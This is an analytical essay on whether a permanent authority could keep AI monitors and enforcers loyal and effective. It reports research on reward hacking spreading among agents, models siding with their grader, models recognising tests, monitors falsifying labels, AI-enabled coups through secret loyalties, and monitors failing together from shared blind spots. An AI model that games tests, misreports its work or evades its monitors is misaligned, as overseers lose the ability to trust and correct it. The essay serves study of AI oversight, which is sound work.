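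Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a widely used design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. In the example, the design makes training runs of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but makes runs of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. Davidson thinks this biases AI companies' own estimates only slightly, because they compare models a few months apart whose training runs are of similar size. The effect could be large for hidden sites, because a fall from 10^26 operations to 10^22 for the same task is a much wider range.

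But researchers have mostly worked on large models because they had ever larger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, developers might find algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An authority that capped the size of training runs would give honest researchers as well as defectors a reason to look for such algorithms.

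Barnett therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research. Inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work, which is feasible while few people can advance the frontier. Interviews would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can repair a flaw it discovers in its hardware monitoring. In the formula for h, a published shortcut permanently raises a and m.

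*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examined whether a power meter outside the chips could reveal training in a data centre whose owner had declared that it only ran finished models. The most successful concealment method was still detected within a day about six times in seven, and it required 93 percent more computation. These results are encouraging for monitors, but if algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for training sixfold each year, it would offset this increase in about four and a half months.

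### Watching a more capable mind

A monitor that finds the right machine still has to work out what the AI running on it is doing. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied this problem with games in which a weaker AI tries to oversee a stronger one. It rated the AIs on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means that the stronger side should score about ten times as much as the weaker. At that gap, the paper estimates that the overseer would succeed about half the time at judging a debate, but only about one time in ten in the three other games, one of which involved finding a flaw planted in a program.

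A theorem from computer science seems to make the monitor's position worse. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether what an arbitrary program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden message. If one could, an inspector could take any calculation that sends no messages and write a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, sends the forbidden message. The program would send the message only if the calculation finishes, so the inspector could use the checker to tell whether any such calculation finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, because someone could always write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

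The authority still has options, because Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must give a correct answer about every program. A checker that may decline to answer can be right whenever it does answer. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, uses such a checker for small programs that users want to run inside its core. It admits a program only after establishing that the program will finish and use only permitted memory, so it rejects some harmless programs. An authority that admitted only minds its inspectors could check would likewise lose some useful designs, but it would not need a checker that could judge every mind correctly.

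Time limits also help, because an inspector can find out whether a program sends the message within its first million steps by running it for that long. But each run tests only one input, and even a 300-bit input has about 10^90 possible values. For some acts, the authority doesn't need to predict what the program will do, because a filter on outgoing messages can block a forbidden one whenever it appears. The filter must be able to recognise the message, which is easy for a launch code and hard for a persuasive lie.

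Rice's theorem also gives no reason to expect m to rise. It applies equally to the programs of the 1950s and to a superintelligent mind, and it limits defectors too, since they have no general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary monitor will do. The practical gap in ability between monitors and the minds they watch could, however, change over time.

An authority could close that gap by forbidding any mind more capable than its monitors. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, testers at least as capable as the mind they test can notice any clue that would let it recognise a test, and so design tests that leave it unsure. They would also understand why a harmful action was harmful. An institution that wanted to build more capable minds could proceed in small steps, with several testers using more computing power to check each decision of a slightly stronger mind. The paper offers this only as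 a hope, and it is unknown whether the method would still work after hundreds of steps.

Monitors can sometimes check work they don't understand. The authority could require a powerful mind to supply a computer-checked proof that a new component meets its specification, so that the mind under inspection does the hard work. But no one can state a claim like "this plan will not weaken the authority" precisely enough to prove it.

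A ban on superior minds also depends on finding the computers that could train one, and training takes less hardware as algorithms improve. The authority would have to keep improving its monitors to stay ahead of what a small hidden site could produce, unless it stopped research on algorithms. Its monitors could then stay as they were, but it would have to enforce the research ban for as long as the authority lasted.

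### Selection for evasiveness

Policing can make the average remaining defector harder to catch even if nobody learns anything. Suppose there are 10,000 secret operations. Each year the authority finds 99 percent of the ordinary ones, but ten happen to be of a kind it finds only 10 percent of the time.

| Year | Ordinary operations | Hard-to-find operations | Share the authority misses |
|---|---|---|---|
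| 1 | 9,990 | 10 | 1 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 8 percent |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 80 percent |

The share of operations that the authority misses has risen from 1 percent to 80 percent, although its methods are as good as they were. The authority is nevertheless much safer than before, because it missed 109 operations in the first year and only seven in the third, when few were left. Risk can therefore fall while m rises, if a, the number of attempts, falls faster.

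The danger begins when the survivors multiply. If each surviving operation doubles every year, the hard-to-find kind grows 1.8-fold a year, and the original ten become more than 3,000 within a decade. In general, if a lineage multiplies R-fold between inspections and each copy has a chance q of detection, the lineage grows whenever

(1 − q) × R > 1

If a lineage doubles between inspections, inspectors have to find more than half its members each time to make it shrink. If it grows tenfold, they have to find more than 90 percent. The authority can therefore tolerate a fairly low detection rate if it inspects often, because R is then small. But it has to reach that rate for the kind of defector it is worst at finding, and an average over all defectors would hide a shortfall there.

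Doctors have dealt with this process since the first antibiotics. A drug kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with less competition. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists a drug, so an infection of a billion bacteria contains about ten that do. If a second drug works in an unrelated way and resistance to it is equally rare, the chance that even one bacterium resists both is about 1 in 10 million. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. If they gave the drugs one after another, the bacteria that survived each drug could multiply before the next, and resistance could build up in stages. An authority with several new methods of detection might similarly do better to introduce them together.

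The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that for a totalitarian state to be permanent on an evolutionary timescale, it would have to last tens of thousands of generations without any change in its subjects' inherited ability to resist or subvert it. As long as people reproduce with mutation and selection, he says, traits that lead people to have more children under the regime will spread and change the psychology its rulers have to manage. A ruling dynasty would change too, since children inherit a random half of each parent's genes and exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children. Miller makes an exception for AI rulers that somehow do not evolve or learn.

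The timescale is plausible. A trait that gives its bearers 1 percent more surviving children per generation would spread from one person in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations, or some 40,000 years, which is a small part of a million years. An authority that kept genetic records would also have thousands of years to notice the trait spreading.

It is less clear that resistance is the trait that would spread. If the authority left most people alone, resisters would have no reason to have more children than others, and if it imprisoned them they would probably have fewer. Deliberate breeding can produce docility quickly. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred foxes for tameness, and by the twentieth generation about a third of the pups sought out human company as dogs do. Miller's objection is strong against the claim that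 a population would stay the same by default, but weaker if an authority watches for change or influences its direction.

The objection also has less force against digital minds, because selection needs variation that passes to the next generation. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that diseases evolve through errors in copying DNA or RNA, and that digital error correction could make such errors extremely rare. AI systems would still come to differ through their experiences, but frequent resets would remove much of that difference, and supervisors could look for any fault that seemed to be copying itself.

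Exact copying works best for the authority's own systems and the minds it licenses, because a defector need not follow the authority's copying rules. If a defector copies one mind exactly, the copies share whatever gives them away, so inspectors who learn to recognise one can search for all of them. If the copies vary, a few may be harder to find, though most changes would not help. Defectors can also redesign a mind deliberately instead of waiting for a lucky variation, and people who have never met may learn from the same failure. Early detection protects against defectors better than exact copying does, because it leaves fewer surviving minds to learn from or copy.

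### Enforcement in living things

Evidence from biology is somewhat encouraging for the authority. Arvid Ågren, Nicholas Davies and Kevin Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, reviewed cooperation from genes within a cell to partnerships between species, and found that it often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* explains that when policing, punishment or sanctions stop members of a group from gaining at one another's expense, each can do better only by helping the whole group reproduce.

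Enforcement can be as simple as responding to a result. Bacteria in the roots of some plants supply nitrogen in return for food, and *Sharing the sandbox* describes how the plant restricts oxygen and nutrients to bacteria that supply too little. The plant responds to the amount of nitrogen it receives, so it does not need to detect how a bacterium cheats. An authority could do the same wherever it can measure a result directly, for example by metering a company's electricity, but not where the harm appears only at the end of an activity.

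Social insects show that better policing can also reduce the number of attempts. In many bee and wasp species, workers can lay eggs, but other workers often destroy them. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks (2006) compared ten species and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed a larger share of those eggs. In the formula, a was lower where m was lower.

The closest parallel to a limit on copying comes from plasmids, small rings of DNA that replicate inside bacteria. A plasmid that copied itself faster would displace the others in its cell, but too many copies can kill the cell. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* models how plasmids evolve to limit their copying. It finds that policing by molecules that inhibit copying is not enough unless the plasmids also evolve to respond to those molecules. Both traits spread because cells with well-regulated plasmids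 do better than other cells.

Relatives have less to gain by cheating each other, so closely related groups need less policing. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that both theory and data from wasps indicate that the most policing occurs in groups whose members are least related. A world of many unrelated digital lineages would therefore probably need much more enforcement than a world of near-identical copies, though variety is one of the things the authority is supposed to protect.

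Policing can also fail. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybees into northern South Africa, where another subspecies lived. Cape workers can produce almost identical daughters without mating. The descendants of a single worker have since spread through the other subspecies' colonies and destroyed great numbers of them, because their eggs largely escape policing. This lineage had little genetic variation, but it needed little because it could already escape detection when it arrived.

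Cancer is the most familiar case of defection inside a single body. A tumour is a lineage of cells that copies itself without the usual restraint, and it has to get past several defences, including the immune system and limits on cell division. In 2001 Vijay Shankaran and colleagues showed that the immune system selects for tumours that can evade it. They transplanted tumours into healthy mice, which rejected 8 of 20 tumours from donor mice that lacked a working immune system but none from donors with normal immune systems. Presumably the immune systems of the normal donors had already eliminated the tumours they could recognise.

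But defences can also keep up as the number of possible defectors grows. Humans and mice have broadly similar lifetime risks of cancer, even though a human has about a thousand times as many cells and lives about 30 times as long. If every cell had the same chance of turning cancerous each year, a human's lifetime risk would be about 30,000 times a mouse's. The epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to this mismatch in the 1970s, and biologists now call it Peto's paradox.

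Orsolya Vincze and colleagues (2022) compared 191 species of zoo mammals and found that the risk of dying of cancer hardly depended on body size or lifespan. George Butler and colleagues (2025) found that larger species get more cancer, but the increase is far smaller than expected from their number of cells. Large animals seem to have evolved better defences. Elephants, for example, have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues (2015) estimated that under 5 percent of captive elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people.

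This is good evidence that a larger population of possible defectors does not doom an enforcer, but poor evidence that an enforcer can be permanent, because a lifetime risk of even 5 percent is very high for an authority that has to last a million years. Evolution also improved these defences because many large animals with weak ones died young, while those with better ones left more offspring. A single world authority could not improve this way, since there would be no others to carry on after it failed. It would have to find its weaknesses through testing and research.

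Another difference is that almost every cancer dies with its host. A new animal grows from a single cell, free of its parents' tumours, and any tumour it develops has to overcome the body's defences from scratch. There are rare exceptions, such as a dog tumour that spreads during mating and has survived for thousands of years. Defectors under a permanent authority could similarly keep passing on what they had learned for as long as the authority lasted.

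Unlike cancer cells evading an immune system, defectors can also plan. But an authority overseeing digital minds could do things that no immune system can. It could study attacks it has never faced, keep a complete record of what each mind did, and decide which kinds of mind may exist. The comparison with biology therefore doesn't settle which side would improve faster once both can think.

### When the authority can stay ahead

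Permanent coordination requires the share of attempts that go undetected to fall faster than the number of attempts grows, unless the authority also gets better at undoing damage. Suppose the authority starts with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, its ability to undo damage stays the same, and cheaper technology doubles the number of serious attempts every decade. If the undetected share falls by two thirds each decade, the chance that the authority ever fails is about 3 percent. If the share only halves, the annual risk stays constant and the authority lasts 1,000 years on average. If the share doesn't fall at all, the authority's chance of surviving drops below 50 percent after about 60 years.

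The first outcome is most plausible if the authority gains control of the hardware while training a dangerous mind still requires a large site, and then slows research that would make small sites sufficient. The authority would also have to permit only minds that its monitors can check, and let capabilities rise no faster than the monitors improve. Defectors would then have to start small, with weaker tools than the authority's, and frequent inspections of several unrelated kinds could find most of their lineages before they multiplied much.

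The authority would probably fall behind if someone leaked a dangerous mind that could run on ordinary equipment, or if such a mind became cheap enough to train at home. Even if it controlled the hardware, it could fall behind by allowing minds that its monitors did not understand, or by relying on one detection method while the defectors who evaded it multiplied. Several of these failures would be hard to reverse, so a single one could end a lead held for centuries.

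Both sides might eventually run out of improvements, and m would then settle at a constant level. The authority's survival would depend on that level. If there were 10,000 attempts a year, and one in 1,000 of the missed attempts were impossible to undo, the authority could miss no more than about one attempt in 14 million to have even odds of lasting a million years. Very capable monitors might manage that, provided they reported what they saw. A monitor that sided with the defectors would fail to report whatever the defectors wanted hidden.

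## Corruption of the enforcer

The fifth premise is that the enforcers stay loyal. An enforcer becomes corrupt when it serves some purpose other than the authority's rules, which can happen in three ways:

- capture: the people who command the enforcers, or who can alter them, use them for their own ends
- misalignment: AI enforcers never had the goals their builders intended, although they seemed to
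- value drift: enforcers that once had the intended goals lose them through experience or further training

An AI inspector might check whether digital workers get the leisure the rules promise them. If a minister tells it to overlook his friends' companies and it obeys, he has captured it. If its training taught it to write reports that its assessors like, whether or not workers get leisure, it is misaligned. If it once cared about leisure, but decades of dealing with employers have persuaded it that ten minutes a week is enough, its values have drifted. In all three cases, the authority receives the same report that the company obeys the rules.

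When an ordinary defector gets past the monitors, the enforcers can often still undo the damage. If the enforcers themselves are corrupted, hardly anyone is left to undo it, so u, the chance that a missed attempt is irreversible, is close to 1. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt to corrupt the enforcers once a decade (a = 0.1), and the authority misses one in 100 of these attempts (m = 0.01). With u at 1, h is 0.001 a year and the authority lasts 1,000 years on average. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it could miss only about one attempt in 140,000.

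### Capture by those in command

Human enforcers can refuse an order. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Human enforcers can also expose a plot, so a plot that needs fewer people is easier to hide. If a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, it stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts. If ten people can carry it out with obedient machines, it stays secret about nine times in ten. Real soldiers influence one another, so the actual difference is probably less extreme.

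Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove this check. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and identify three dangers. Leaders could staff an institution with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the institution but actually serve that person. Or a few people could gain sole use of the capabilities a coup requires. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

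Once AI systems build their own successors, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on. A coup could succeed without every system sharing that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues point out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The report is about ordinary states, but a permanent authority would have some of these weaknesses by design. It would be immune to strikes and mutinies because it had replaced its human enforcers, and safe from rivals because it held capabilities that nobody else had.

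Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that several independent teams test whether the systems do so. Auditors would search for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the training code. Security measures would have to work even against a company's own senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to seize power. Several independent groups would also have access to the most capable AI.

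Most of these precautions would suit a world authority. It could divide command of its enforcers among several bodies and have the enforcers refuse any order that exceeds a body's powers. Sharing the most capable AI with independent groups would suit it less well, because the authority survives by being much stronger than everyone else. The groups would probably have to belong to the authority, and they might lose much of their independence after a few centuries of working together.

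Preventing capture also conflicts with repairing mistakes. If enforcers accept every correction from their commanders, a commander can misuse them by calling his order a correction. If they accept none, nobody can redirect them after they start work, whether to misuse them or to fix a flaw in their goals. Requiring several officials to approve each change is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the authority exposed to anything that corrupts those officials together, such as a shared ideology or a threat to all of them.

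A usurper would have a similar problem. Once he had dismissed the people who might have resisted him, he would depend completely on AI systems whose goals he might be unable to check. The people he dismissed would also have been the best placed to stop those systems if they turned out to be misaligned.

### Guards who watch one another

If monitors watch the enforcers, someone has to watch the monitors. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) asks whether this must lead to an endless chain of guards, as the Roman poet Juvenal's question suggests. He gives the example of three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so every guard is watched without needing a fourth.

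Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must make the watched guard behave truthfully. For that to happen, each guard must be able to recognise wrongdoing and must do better by reporting it than by taking a share of the loot. Somebody must also act on the report. Finally, the guards must not all agree to steal the treasure together, since there is nobody outside the circle to object.

A bigger circle makes such an agreement harder for human guards. If the treasure is worth 90 and an honest career is worth 20 to each guard, three guards gain by stealing it, because each gets 30. Ten guards would get only 9 each, so if the theft needs all of them, they would do better to stay honest. Copies of one AI might not have to divide anything. If they all want the same change in how the world is run, each gets everything it wants when the change happens, so a circle of 10,000 copies may be no harder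 to corrupt than a circle of three.

Whether a guard benefits from reporting misconduct also depends on what the guards expect of one another. Reporting is worthwhile if they all expect it to lead to punishment, but if they all expect the others to ignore reports, anyone who files one only makes enemies. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) reviews Hurwicz's account of enforcement and proposes an alternative that allows for this, based on "curb sets". A curb set is a group of strategies that nobody has reason to leave while they expect everyone else to stay within it. One institution can have several such sets, some honest and some corrupt, and shared expectations can determine which of them prevails. A circle of guards therefore has to start out honest, and an unpunished scandal could make it corrupt even if its rules don't change.

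Hurwicz also describes ways to end the chain without a circle. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", want to uphold the rules and have enough power or respect to discipline others. In a democracy, voters can act as the highest guardians by dismissing officials who tolerate corruption. Self-interest can also be enough. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. Higher judicial officials organised a sting that led to arrests, partly to advance their own careers.

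Some of these solutions carry over to an automated authority better than others. An AI that sincerely wants to uphold the rules would be an ideal intervenor, but it is uncertain whether anyone can build one. Voters can dismiss an official only if the enforcers accept the dismissal, and human voters would have little recourse if the machines refused. Stings carry over best, because testers can stage far more of them for an AI than for a police officer.

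### Monitors with a shared blind spot

An authority could also have several monitors check each enforcer. If each of five independent monitors misses 10 percent of corrupt acts, all five miss only one act in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

But suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects all five, such as a kind of deception that none of them understands. The five together then miss about 1 percent of all acts (a tenth of 10 percent), which is 1,000 times worse than before. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

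| Share of each monitor's misses with a common cause | Acts that five monitors all miss | Acts that ten monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If any of the monitors' misses have a common cause, adding monitors soon stops helping. To miss no more than one corrupt act in a million with monitors like these, an authority would need fewer than one in 100,000 of each monitor's misses to come from that cause, however many monitors it employed. It would also have trouble measuring so small a fraction, which would take millions of staged acts of corruption.

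AI monitors that are copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when given the same evidence, so five copies may be hardly more reliable than one. Different briefings and some randomness in their answers help a little. Using monitors from different developers should help more, though they may still have been trained on much of the same text.

Monitors can also detect a problem and misreport it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from July 2026 of misconduct by frontier models from several developers. The misconduct included falsifying the labels used in AI monitoring. Case studies show that this can happen, but not how often.

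### Cheating that spreads among agents

A lapse in one enforcer could also cause lapses in others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on this, 17 in total, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents (counting an agent as new in each round). Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the incorrect test or reported it.

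Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share that copied it fell from 96 to 68 percent.

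In one experiment, Vaid had another instance of the same model review each submission, and it approved only 1 cheat in 172. A copy can evidently be good at detecting a fault it shares, at least when the fault is visible in the code and reviewing is its only job. However, about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat (59 of 172) went on to cheat, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected.

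Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time and the rest 2 percent. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12 percent. In a separate experiment with small teams and no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings did much less, and 82 percent of agents cheated despite them.

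The worrying case for an authority is an inspector that approves a violation and records the decision where other inspectors will consult it. The whole force could adopt the approval as a precedent within hours, and a monitoring system that had worked well for centuries could start to miss most violations of that kind.

The experiments also give some support for resets. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the bad influence disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

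These results cover one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread among AI agents, but an authority that tested its enforcers one at a time could easily miss a tendency to copy one another.

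### Models that side with their grader

Misalignment may be harder to notice, because a misaligned enforcer can behave well while it is being scored. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn the goals its developers intended, or it might learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right things.

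Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to measure whether a model is seeking reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

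An early version of the model broke its promise 40 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a larger set of programming tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less.

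The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right authority. Their claims are limited to the settings they tested, mostly programming, and to versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model receives. They explain that reward-seeking might be difficult to train away because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the same score as one that shares the developers' aims. Training on that score therefore doesn't favor the second model.

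A reward-seeking enforcer would uphold the authority's rules as long as a sound grader was scoring it. Anyone who took control of the grading would also control the enforcers, so this form of misalignment would make capture easier. It is also unclear what such an enforcer would do when it believed nobody would ever grade its actions, and over a million years some enforcers would probably face that situation.

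### Selection inside training

An authority created to hold back competitive selection would be using a form of it to make its enforcers, because training strengthens whichever habits earn high scores. Reward-seeking may therefore spread for the same reason that fast-copying minds do. If a habit appears in 1 percent of attempts and each round of training raises its odds by 10 percent, it appears in about half of attempts after 48 rounds.

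Biologists describe this process with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly each attempt shows some trait, w measures how much training reinforces that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The trait's average level rises when attempts that show more of it tend to be reinforced more, even if the trait does nothing to earn that reinforcement. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. An unrewarded trait became more common when it accompanied good actions, became rarer when it accompanied poor ones, and could not change if no action displayed it. Suppose an authority rewards inspectors for finding violations, and those that find the most also happen to be the most contemptuous of the people they inspect. Contempt would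 then spread through the force even though nobody had rewarded it.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general way to measure such pressures in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that helps with only one of 100 kinds of task is reinforced only on that kind, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* derives a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Enforcers need varied training to deal with varied defectors, so an authority could not easily avoid this pressure.

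Selection also acts on whole enforcers if the authority makes more copies of the successful ones. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies how agents resolve conflicts between their objectives, using theory and experiments with small networks, and concludes that what persists under copying depends on what the environment rewards. If the authority judged inspectors partly by how few complaints employers made, lenient inspectors would gradually replace strict ones, and the values of the force would drift even if no individual inspector's values changed.

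Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disregard instructions in general. Better forecasts would also help, because an authority that could predict which habits a training plan would strengthen could reject the plan before it produced an enforcer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an equation from population genetics, with one constant fitted to a single training run, to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

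### AI researchers that repair AI

AI may also be able to correct many of these faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, applying it for about half an hour on one chip and checking the scores. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers withheld one test from them completely.

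The agents' leading methods reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had not seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method did better than the best human one on all seven failures the researchers addressed, after about six hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

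Monitors detected cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 records of the agents' work, and the researchers excluded those cases. The monitor that read each method's code before training was another instance of Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent and its monitor might have shared blind spots.

This result is encouraging for an authority because it suggests that work on well-understood faults could become cheap and continuous. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. However, the method depends on having several tests for the fault, because agents that worked towards a single test produced improvements that did not generalise. It would therefore not help with the faults an authority would most fear, which are those for which nobody had yet written a test.

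Anthropic also acknowledges that the project did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters greatly for a long-lived enforcer, because retraining once a decade would mean 100,000 rounds in a million years, each of which might weaken what an earlier round had repaired. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 new environments, but it still describes the field as lacking a principled account of how an agent's training history affects its later goals.

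The experiments on misconduct are equally limited as forecasts. They tested models that nobody had designed for permanent loyalty, on tasks lasting minutes or hours. An authority could take far more care, so the reported rates are a poor guide to how its enforcers would behave. The experiments do show that ordinary training and teamwork can produce cheating or deference to a grader without anyone intending it, and that some of these tendencies appear only when researchers look for them in a particular way.

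### Testing loyalty

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the strongest case that AI enforcers could stay loyal. Human officials always have other desires, such as status or survival, while designers who understood AI well enough could build a system that cared more single-mindedly about its task. Because the system would be digital, testers could then check it by simulating high-stakes situations and inspecting its thoughts. They could offer a million fake bribes to copies of one AI before any of them started work, whereas a police force can offer a recruit only a few.

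The supervision could continue afterwards. Besides resets and majority votes, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using other AI systems to check the enforcer. They could block its catastrophic decisions, even if they could not judge every decision it made, and look for thoughts that cast doubt on the institution's original principles. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

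The main difficulty in testing an enforcer is that nobody can sensibly give it a real chance to overthrow the authority. Testers have to infer what it would do from situations in which it could not succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith proposes making sure that an AI follows instructions in safe situations and isn't merely pretending to, then studying how its behaviour generalises until developers can be justifiably confident about the dangerous ones. That science is still at an early stage. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, some models remarked that a situation looked like a test and chose their answer accordingly.

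Testing can still restrain a disloyal enforcer that can't tell tests from real opportunities to revolt, because it has to consider that any opportunity might be a test. An enforcer with far more to gain from a successful revolt than to lose by failing a test would hold back only if it thought nearly all its opportunities were tests, but an authority could stage that many. Since testing would only deter the enforcer without making it loyal, it would fail the first time the enforcer became sure an opportunity was real.

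Inspecting the model's internals could provide evidence without staging anything. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that extra training on a narrow subject leaves marks in a model's internal activity, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them. This might help auditors find a loyalty that someone added late in development. It is less clear that such tools would reveal a goal that formed gradually throughout training, as deference to the grader seems to have done in o3.

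Optimists such as Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could solve the alignment problem given enough time and effort, but take no position on whether they will. Their arguments do not rule out every source of drift. They also warn that if people fail to solve the problem and keep building more numerous and capable AI systems, misaligned systems could come to rule the world, and a familiar human world without permanent institutions would probably not result.

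### Capability and understanding

The evidence does not suggest that corruption simply increases with capability. In Vaid's experiments, seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1, an older model, and from 17 to 58 percent in the newer gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The models' training probably mattered more than their capability. The model o3 did defer more to the grader as it became more capable, but both changes came from one training run in which developers did not try to give it good aims.

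Poor understanding therefore looks like the main cause of misalignment and value drift. A more capable enforcer can do more damage and is better at recognising tests, so the risk grows when capability increases faster than people's understanding of the systems they use. A dominant authority would have time to improve its understanding, but if the enforcers it had built during the race for dominance were already corrupt, they might not let it inspect them.

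Better understanding of AI does not reliably reduce the risk of capture. A method that lets builders give an enforcer exactly the goals they choose would also work for a usurper who gained access to the training. An authority could destroy that access once it was satisfied with its enforcers, but it would then be unable to correct any mistake in their goals. If it kept the access, it would have to protect it from every ambitious official for as long as the access existed.

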